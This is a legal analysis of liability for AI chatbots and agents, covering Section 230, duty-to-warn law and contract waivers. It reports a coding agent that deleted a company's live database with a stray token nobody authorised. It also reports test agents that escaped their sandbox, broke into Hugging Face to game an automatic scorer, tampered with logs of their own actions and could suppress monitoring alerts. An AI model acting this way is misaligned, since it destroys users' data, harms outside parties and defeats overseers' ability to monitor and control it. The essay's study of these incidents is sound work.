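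The issue for a chatbot is therefore who wrote the answer. Tiru Chabba was one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*, his widow, Vandana Joshi, argues in her suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT generates its own detailed responses and does not just display other people's content. The statute counts anyone even partly responsible for developing content as its provider. A model that selects facts and puts them into new sentences seems to do at least that much, even if, as OpenAI could argue, the underlying facts came from public sources.

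Stan reported in June 2026 that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Judge Conway did not need to consider the statute in *Garcia*, where the defendants relied on free speech. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI made about him (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Section 230 usually defeats defamation claims over words that a user wrote.

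The statute still protects companies that distribute other people's software. In September 2026 a federal judge in California held that it barred claims over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's Play Store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs had accused Google of falsely advertising the store as safe, and the judge allowed them to revise their complaint.

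### Warning others about a dangerous user

Besides requiring product warnings, American law sometimes requires a person to warn others about someone else. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, had told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

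Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and the court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect reasonably identifiable victims. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), twenty-nine states now impose a duty to warn or protect, seventeen more permit therapists to disclose threats, and four recognise no such duty. In California, a therapist satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the police and the threatened person.

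Lior, a law professor, argues that courts should extend a narrow version of this duty to AI companies. Her main example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the killer's account in June 2025 because of what she had written. Its staff considered telling the authorities but decided against it because they saw no evidence of an immediate risk of serious harm to others.

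Lior thinks disclosure is easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist, because only the therapist has to break a strict duty of confidentiality. Her approach would also let courts ask whether the company acted reasonably once it saw the warning signs, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product. She cites a suit in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. Google's systems had reportedly flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

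Lior acknowledges several difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, there may be no identifiable victim, and a broad duty could lead companies to spy on users or to stop monitoring them to avoid learning of threats. According to the OpenAI figures in Lines's complaint, about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No company could sensibly alert somebody about each of them. Lior would start with conversations that software has flagged and a person has reviewed, which seems the only workable version.

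The Florida State shooting is a harder case than Tumbler Ridge. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Joshi alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about mass shootings, his weapons and the busiest times at the student union (Claims Journal, 2026). She says these questions together made it clear that he might be planning an attack on his own university (CyberScoop). She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

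OpenAI says publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers and is not responsible for the crime. In September it asked the federal court to dismiss Joshi's case, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October Joshi responded to a separate defence, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

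OpenAI has a good argument that *Tarasoff* does not apply. Joshi complains that nothing flagged the conversations, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI's own staff had read them. Unlike Poddar, Ikner did not name a victim. But Joshi's case does not depend entirely on *Tarasoff*. Under the Florida rule that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, a company that creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions against it, and Joshi can argue that those precautions included a system for flagging violent plans. The court would then have to decide whether selling a chatbot creates the risk of a shooting, which goes further than what Garcia asked the court to accept.

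### From conversation to action

Several defences from the chatbot cases would be weaker in a suit over an agent. Cancelling a clinic appointment expresses no idea, so under Judge Conway's distinction the patient's claim would concern the agent's design, and a free speech defence would be hard to sustain. That defence would be more plausible for an agent that writes to strangers, as Chris Boyd's did, although he objected to the number of messages more than to their content.

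Section 230 would probably not protect the companies behind the agent from liability for its actions, since no one else provided the cancellation. It might protect a marketplace that hosts other people's skills, by analogy with the Play Store. That would be doubtful if the framework's makers had rewritten the skill or their software had chosen and installed it without asking.

Causation is simpler in the clinic case in one respect, because nobody made a decision between the model's output and the cancellation. Sewell's death and the shooting at Florida State both followed a human decision, which defendants can argue was the real cause. Causation is harder to prove in another respect, because Garcia and Lines could each say what they or their families would have done with a warning, but the patient cannot say what the deployer would have done. Her standing to sue is less of a problem, at least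 in Florida, whose courts extend strict liability to foreseeable bystanders.

The *Tarasoff* duty has a small role here. When an agent causes harm by mistake, the danger comes from the product, and ordinary negligence and product rules apply. *Tarasoff* would matter if a user deliberately used an agent to harm someone. A developer that supplies its model through an interface could have better evidence of the danger than a chatbot company, since the agent's steps pass through its servers and may identify the target. The developer of a downloaded model would not see those steps.

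Florida's advertising claim may be the one that applies best to AI agents. A company that promises an agent can book a family's holiday invites the customer to hand over passwords and payment details. Failing to warn that the agent makes mistakes is then more dangerous than it would be for a chatbot, whose answers the customer can read before acting.

However, the kind of loss will often weaken the plaintiff's case. Garcia, Lines and Joshi sued over death or bodily injury, which tort law compensates most readily. Many agent accidents instead destroy data or run up bills, and a business that loses its files may have to rely on the contract it accepted when it signed up.

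## PocketOS: an agent deletes a company's data on a cloud host

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS had accepted terms from each of the suppliers it might blame.

### Nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS was the deployer. Its agent framework was Cursor, a coding tool from the company Anysphere, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its cloud host was Railway. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave this account on X the next day:

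1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets one program give commands to another company's service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
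4. It sent Railway a single deletion command, which took effect without any request for confirmation.
5. The volume held live customer data. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

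Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Cooper as saying that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, but he must have been counting from a later conversation. Railway could restore the data because it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, as its employee Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

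Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and used an old part of Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, had not checked, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. This became the most quoted statement about the incident. Live Science cautions that a language model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. A court would therefore learn more from the log of commands than from the agent's explanation.

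### What the suppliers had told their customers

In *Pittman v. Upjohn Co.* (1994), a drug case, the Tennessee Supreme Court said that an adequate warning must convey the scope of the danger and the seriousness of the possible harm, and must be prominent enough to alert a reasonably careful person. An instruction may be inadequate if it leaves out the consequences of ignoring it.

Cursor had given a fairly good warning about one danger. On its security page, *Agent Security*, it told users in 2025 that AI may behave unexpectedly and that terminal commands, which the agent runs directly on the computer, need approval by default. It advised against "Run Everything", the mode that removes this check, and cautioned that the allowlist, a list of commands that users approve in advance, is not a security control. In a version of the page from shortly after the incident, Cursor told users never to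 use "Run Everything".

Crane points out that Cursor's documentation also described "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying live systems. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." A reassurance like the one in Cursor's documentation can undo a warning on another page.

Crane's post does not mention which mode he was using, so it is unclear how the deletion command got past the approval step. If he had turned approvals off, he had ignored a clear warning, but if he had kept the defaults, the product did not work as Cursor described. At least one other user found the defaults confusing and complained in a forum thread, *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, that the allowlist did not block anything. By June 2026 Cursor had made "Auto-review" the default, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). In this mode a classifier,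 a program that sorts commands by risk, decides which ones to let through. Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that the classifier can make mistakes and "is not a security boundary".

Railway's warnings were weaker. Crane says that the page where he created the token had no warning that the token could delete storage volumes, and that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower kinds of token existed, but concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". That concession matters more to a failure-to-warn claim than whether narrower tokens existed. Railway did disclose in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but a customer who sees a feature called "backups" has little reason to look for that sentence.

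Railway's dashboard may even have misled people. It gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, while deletion through the API was immediate. Anyone who knew only the dashboard would reasonably have expected the same delay everywhere.

Anthropic had described the hazard most precisely. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, said that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding work without asking first. In one example, the model could not log in to GitHub and used an access token it had found that belonged to someone else. Few of Cursor's customers would read such a long document. But Cursor is the kind of informed buyer a supplier may be able to rely on, and it could have turned the finding into a short on-screen message.

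Crane has an unusually simple argument for causation, since he wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete live data. A court might discount this as hindsight, but it is plausible, because he needed the token only for web domains and a narrower one would have been enough.

### Why tort law may not cover lost data

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. The reports from April mention no lawsuit, so his possible claims can only be judged by analogy.

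A design claim against Railway looks strong at first. In the Texas tire case, Martinez relied on other manufacturers' designs to show that a safer design was practical. Crane could rely on Railway's own dashboard, which already delayed deletions by 48 hours. Railway added the same delay to its API within days of the incident. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove a defect, but the dashboard's delay predated the deletion.

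The difficulty is the economic loss rule, which generally bars product liability claims for purely financial loss. In the leading case, *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued over faulty turbines. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim because the turbines had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that a commercial buyer can negotiate a warranty, buy insurance or pay less for a product without a warranty, so contract law should decide who bears the loss. The rule does not apply to personal injury or to damage to property other than the product.

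PocketOS would argue that its database was other property, since neither Railway nor Cursor had sold it. American courts have disagreed about whether a loss of data is property damage. In a 2000 insurance dispute, a federal court in Arizona treated a distributor's loss of computer programming in a power cut as physical damage. In another insurance dispute in 2003, the Fourth Circuit held that harm to software and data was not damage to tangible property. Some courts also apply the economic loss rule to other property when the contract was plainly about that kind of loss. That would weaken a claim against Railway more than one against Cursor, because keeping data safe is much of what a database host sells.

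The recovery of the data further weakened a tort claim, because PocketOS could no longer say that anyone had permanently destroyed its property. Its remaining losses, a weekend of emergency work and any customers who left, were ordinary financial losses.

The car rental firms are worse off, because they had no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the area, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979) let a restaurant sue a contractor whose delay in renovating its premises had hurt its business, but that contractor knew whose business depended on the work. Railway probably did not know which rental firms relied on PocketOS, so the firms' case looks more like the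 gas leak. They could still sue PocketOS under whatever contract they had with it.

Fraud is one exception to the rule. The California Supreme Court allowed a helicopter maker to sue a supplier that had issued false certificates for its parts (*Robinson Helicopter v. Dana*, 2004). Calling a copy in the same volume a "backup", or promising guardrails that "can" stop destructive commands, is misleading at worst, and it would be hard to prove that either company knowingly lied.

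### A warning is not a waiver

That leaves the contracts, which often contain both warnings and waivers. A warning gives people information they can use to avoid harm, and a court judges it by whether it was clear and reached them. A waiver is an agreement not to hold someone responsible if the harm happens, and a court asks whether the person accepted it and whether the law allows it. A company can therefore hold a valid waiver from a customer it never effectively warned.

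In June 2025 Cursor added to its terms a list of the limitations of AI models and a statement that users bear all the risks (Schneider 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). The list is a poor warning. It mentions errors, trouble with idioms and a lack of creativity, but not that an agent might find a stray key and use it to delete a database.

Four clauses in Cursor's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in September 2026, would matter most:

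- **Automatic execution (1.7).** A user who enables automatic running of code assumes "all risks" of it, expressly including data loss.
- **Warranties (14).** Cursor provides the service "as is" and disclaims every implied warranty, such as the usual promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose.
- **Indirect loss (15.1).** Cursor does not pay for lost profits or other consequential losses, even if it knew that they were possible.
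- **Cap (15.2).** Cursor's total liability is whatever the customer paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater.

A customer paying $20 a month could thus recover at most $120, less than an hour of a lawyer's time costs. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the clause on automatic execution was already in force when the agent deleted the database. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, because a signed *Master Services Agreement* with Cursor replaces the public ones.

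PocketOS could argue that the clause on automatic execution does not apply. The clause applies to a user who "enables" the feature, and Cursor undertakes to label the feature clearly. If the command ran under a default setting that Crane never changed, he arguably did not enable the feature. Even if this argument succeeded, the cap would still apply.

American courts usually enforce such clauses between businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods and is often consulted in software cases, a limit on consequential damages is presumptively unfair when a consumer product injures someone, but not when the loss is commercial. California law does not let a contract excuse fraud or deliberate injury. In 2007 the state's supreme court also refused to enforce a release from gross negligence, in a case about a girl who drowned at a city's summer camp. Crane would have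 to argue that running an API with no confirmation and no undo was gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. That argument is difficult because automated scripts had used the same method for years.

He might not be able to rely on Californian law against Cursor anyway, because Cursor's newer terms specify the law and courts of Texas, including for disputes over earlier events.

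Railway's *Terms of Service* likewise make customers responsible for their credentials, cap damages and require arbitration. Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, a company accepts the contract simply by using the service. It is not public which of these agreements applied to PocketOS.

The litigator David Partida uses this incident to introduce AI disputes in Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law*. He observes that courts have so far tended to hold the company that deployed an AI system responsible, and he expects older disputes over technology contracts to guide judges on liability caps and disclaimers. Together, these tendencies could leave a company like PocketOS owing its own customers for the failure while recovering only a few hundred dollars from its suppliers. Under the 1998 Restatement, caps and disclaimers would not defeat a claim for personal injury from a new product, even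 if the injured person had agreed to them.

### When a cloud host is more than a landlord

A landlord who rents out a workshop is not normally liable when the tenant's machine hurts somebody. A host that only rents out servers can argue that it is in the same position, since its customers choose what to install. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its agreement with customers that they use other companies' content "at your election". It promises reasonable measures to help them secure their data but does not promise that the data will be safe.

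But a landlord is responsible for the stairs and locks that he controls. Railway wrote the API and designed the page that issued the token, so a claim over them concerns its own conduct. Railway would also struggle to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*. Crane says that on 23 April, the day before his own loss, Railway was promoting a connector that lets agents manage its servers. Cooper's first reply to Crane included "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. That suggests the company had already thought about the danger, although Cooper may have meant tests of Railway's own assistant.

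Railway would answer that its API treated the command like any other command with a valid key, and that PocketOS had left a powerful key where its agent could read it. PocketOS also had no recent backup elsewhere. A jury would probably blame both companies. Lior told Axios that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share of liability when their choices contribute to harm, and Railway's token page is a good example of such a choice.

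Hosts are changing their software and their contracts. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* set out how responsibility is shared when an AI tool acts on a customer's account. Railway now recommends its connector, which keeps no tokens on the user's disk and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab wrote that with the connector "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Publishing that claim is risky because a customer who relied on it might call it an express warranty. Agents have continued to delete data elsewhere, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that one erased 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September.

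A host that offers an agent ready to run, as Tencent and others did with OpenClaw, may count as a seller of the software, which would make it strictly liable for defects. American courts have disagreed over whether Amazon is likewise a seller of the goods that other companies list on its marketplace.

Angela Bolger, the plaintiff in *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a Hong Kong company trading under another name. The battery exploded and burned her badly. A California appeals court rejected Amazon's argument that it had merely provided an online marketplace. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her money, shipped it in its own packaging and restricted the seller's contact with her, and it might be the only company she could realistically sue. The court also rejected a Section 230 defence, because her claim concerned Amazon's part in the sale,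 not the words of the listing. A year later, in *Loomis v. Amazon.com*, another California court extended the reasoning to a hoverboard that Amazon had never stored or shipped.

The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler was severely injured when she swallowed a battery from a remote control that her family had bought through Amazon's site. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote but never owned it. The court held that when an injury arises from a sale, only those who gave up legal ownership of the product are sellers, so Amazon was not one.

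The California approach could apply to a host with a one-click OpenClaw button. The host attracts the customer, sets the terms and collects the money for servers and model use, and as in *Loomis*, it does not matter that it never handles a physical object. The host can argue in its defence that the software is free and that the customer could download it directly from the project. A host that lists hundreds of applications uploaded by others has a better defence than one that advertises an agent on its home page.

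In Texas the host would start from a stronger position, since nobody transfers title to software under an open licence. However, the court limited its test to sales, and Texas law separately treats anyone who designs or assembles a product and puts it on the market as a manufacturer. A host might become a manufacturer by adding its own instructions to an agent. The *Terms of Service* of RailPush, a small company that offers a managed version of OpenClaw, allow it to do this, including on safety limits. If those instructions led the agent to act wrongly, RailPush would have to defend its own design.

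Treating the host as a seller would change little for a customer like PocketOS, whose loss was financial. It would matter a great deal to the clinic patient, who was physically harmed and never accepted the host's terms. Under the California decisions, the host might have to pay her even without proof that it had been careless.

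## The attack on Hugging Face: harm to people no warning reached

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike PocketOS, which had chosen its suppliers and could have read their terms, Hugging Face had not installed the agents, and nobody had told it about the test.

### The break-in and its discovery

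According to OpenAI (2026), it tested its models' hacking ability without the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems. The agents worked in an isolated environment and could fetch software packages only through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet through it and entered Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen passwords and keys.

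At OpenAI's request, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

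The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a few accounts on other companies' services.

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described more than 17,000 recorded events, advised users to replace their access tokens and stated that it had informed the police. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's systems raised an alert on 19 July, its staff found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

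### Why warning law fits badly

In the clinic example, a warning could pass from the model developer to the framework's maintainers and then to the deployer. OpenAI filled at least the developer and deployer roles itself, because it had trained the models and was running the agents, so it had no customer to warn.

American product liability also depends on selling or distributing a product. OpenAI says that the model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that it never meant to release. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was due to go on public sale on 9 July, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), so it reached customers during the attack. But OpenAI had made the tested version less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and the agents reached Hugging Face because of OpenAI's test, not a sale. In a statement about a multistate demand for information, the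 Pennsylvania Attorney General says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. Product liability might apply if a court took "released" to mean that OpenAI supplied the model to customers, but OpenAI's account contradicts that reading.

Hugging Face would also have to show that a warning to somebody would have prevented the harm. It would have learned little from a public notice that agents under test might escape, since any company that runs servers already expects hackers.

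A specific alert might have helped, and OpenAI had some of the information for one. In May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents moving through OpenAI's network, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. The main attack began on 8 July. But nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew in June that Hugging Face would be the target, and the *Tarasoff* duty usually depends on an identifiable victim. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI failed to contain its agents, because stopping the test would have protected every possible victim, including any that OpenAI could not identify.

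### What Hugging Face could claim

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company would not sue for now, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. If it did sue, it would have several possible claims.

Negligence is the most natural claim. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The law does not judge negligence by hindsight, but the alert of 27 June reached staff who could have acted on it at the time.

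Other victims may have no such evidence, because a developer will not publish a long investigation for every small website its agents disturb. Lior told Axios that courts could infer fault from the event itself, as they might when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan similarly proposes that if a model does something closely resembling a crime, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

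Hugging Face would also have to show a loss that negligence law covers. It hired forensic specialists and rebuilt the compromised machines. Its claim is stronger than that of the businesses in the California gas leak case because the agents entered its own computers, but a court that did not regard lost or exposed data as property damage might still reject much of it. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to some purely financial harm of this kind. Users who only spent an hour replacing their tokens have little to claim under either approach.

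**Computer misuse** law looks like a closer fit, but intent is a problem. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, and its main hacking provisions require that someone knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the question of whether a company is exposed to liability when the intruder was an agent that no person had told to break in. A commentator quoted by eNCA says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same. Courts can attribute an employee's intentions to an employer, but it is unsettled whether they would do this for software.

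In August 2026, a U.S. appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the same Act that Perplexity's agents had unlawfully accessed Amazon customers' accounts, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Those agents were working for human users. Hugging Face could show more easily than Amazon that nobody had given permission, but it would have more trouble identifying a person who wanted the access.

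**Trespass** to computer equipment raises the same question about intent and normally also requires damage. In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Hugging Face could cite the machines it had to rebuild as evidence of damage.

Hugging Face may also have a contract claim, because OpenAI was its customer. If Hugging Face's terms forbid customers from interfering with its systems, it could argue that OpenAI broke them, although the agents do not seem to have used OpenAI's own account.

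Experts told the Independent Tribune that people whose data was exposed may also be able to sue Hugging Face, which could then claim against the agent's developer.

### California's suit

Two further claims, public nuisance and unfair competition, do not require a sale to the victim. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought both when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

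OpenAI had called the attack "unprecedented". Bonta alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable", because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI removed protections for its experiments, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

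The unfair competition claim comes closest to a failure-to-warn claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant watch. Eight other states had made a similar argument in October about ChatGPT's safety. As in Florida's suit, the state need not prove what a better-informed victim would have done. This helps Bonta's case, because Hugging Face could probably have done very little even if better informed.

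A public nuisance is a condition that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community, such as a polluted river. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. OpenAI could argue that it has since improved its monitoring and isolation, so a court has nothing left to stop. Bonta answers that the testing itself is dangerous. He cites attacks on other targets and OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. It is less clear that a risk of future break-ins, mostly into private companies' computers, interferes with a public right.

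He also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, treats this as a central accusation. The accusation matters beyond this case because other victims may never learn whose agent harmed them.

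Bonta seeks civil penalties and orders that would make OpenAI end the nuisance, change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint's title does not mention damages for Hugging Face, which would probably need its own suit to recover its costs.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. These disclosures help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but they also make it harder to argue that the danger was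 unforeseeable.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a 22 November newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so the court is unlikely to rule on the merits soon. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

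Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought a separate suit against more companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It alleges that agents affected other third parties, including an Australian government health database and the Philadelphia police, who received a false report. Private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general.

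### Warnings after the event

Some American states recognise the post-sale duty to warn that Sharkey mentions. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement on products requires such a warning if a reasonable person in the seller's position would give one, which is the case when four conditions hold:

1. The seller is aware, or ought to be, of a substantial danger that its product creates for people or property.
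2. It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Section 10 would not have helped Hugging Face, because the company had not bought the models and it found the break-in before OpenAI did. The owners of the other accounts the agents entered were more like the people section 10 protects, since OpenAI could identify them and they may not have known about the intrusions. OpenAI says it has been notifying the services' owners directly.

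The section could matter more to OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power. Booking an early appointment at a fully booked clinic is such a task. OpenAI knows who its customers are, and a deployer could act on the finding by limiting how long an agent keeps trying. By August customers almost certainly knew about the attack, but far fewer would have known about this risk. The clinic patient could therefore argue that a developer that had learned this from its own tests should have told the deployer.

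California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI had no duty to report this incident. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED reads it as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

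The state might have had an argument against that reading. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, but METR and Redwood found that the agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions. The state would still have had to prove the greater risk of catastrophe.

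New York's RAISE Act gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Even if both laws had covered the events of July, the value of a report would have depended on when the reporting period began. The main attack lasted from 8 to 13 July.

| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: security alert about agents moving through OpenAI's network | 30 June | 12 July |
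| 20 July: evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

A report could have come before the main attack only if it concerned the June alert and the shorter deadline applied. But in June the agents had apparently not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so the alert alone would probably not have counted as a critical incident. To prevent such attacks, a law would have to cover escapes that have not yet caused harm.

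The reports also go to the state, and neither law requires a developer whose agents attack a company to tell that company. KQED contrasts this with California's rule that hacked companies must disclose data breaches. A victim may have to notify its users even though the developer of the attacking agent has no duty to notify the victim.

### What AB 316 leaves a defendant to argue

The California statute AB 316 took effect six months before the attack, so OpenAI cannot raise the timing objection it might raise against Michael Lines. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously but expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis.

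OpenAI therefore could not defend a negligence claim by saying that the agents had acted on their own. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to act as they did, and much of the same evidence would support that argument. The flaw that let the agents out was unknown before they found it. However, in April a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system, and it had gone further than he asked. Bonta also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so those public warnings may help prove that it foresaw the danger.

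OpenAI could also argue that others share the blame. Hugging Face had two weaknesses in how it processed datasets, which it fixed afterwards, and another company had written the faulty package service. A jury might assign each of them a share, though probably a small one, because OpenAI's agents exploited the flaws.

AB 316 does not impose strict liability, so a careful developer can still win. OpenAI's best argument is that it has to remove a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous the model is. That is a good reason to switch off the filters, but it does not explain why the company continued the test after the June alert.

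The statute is of limited use in computer-misuse claims. The federal Act requires the plaintiff to prove intent. When OpenAI says that nobody intended the break-in, it is disputing that element rather than raising a defence, so the plaintiff must still prove intent despite a state law about defences.

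## The EU Product Liability Directive

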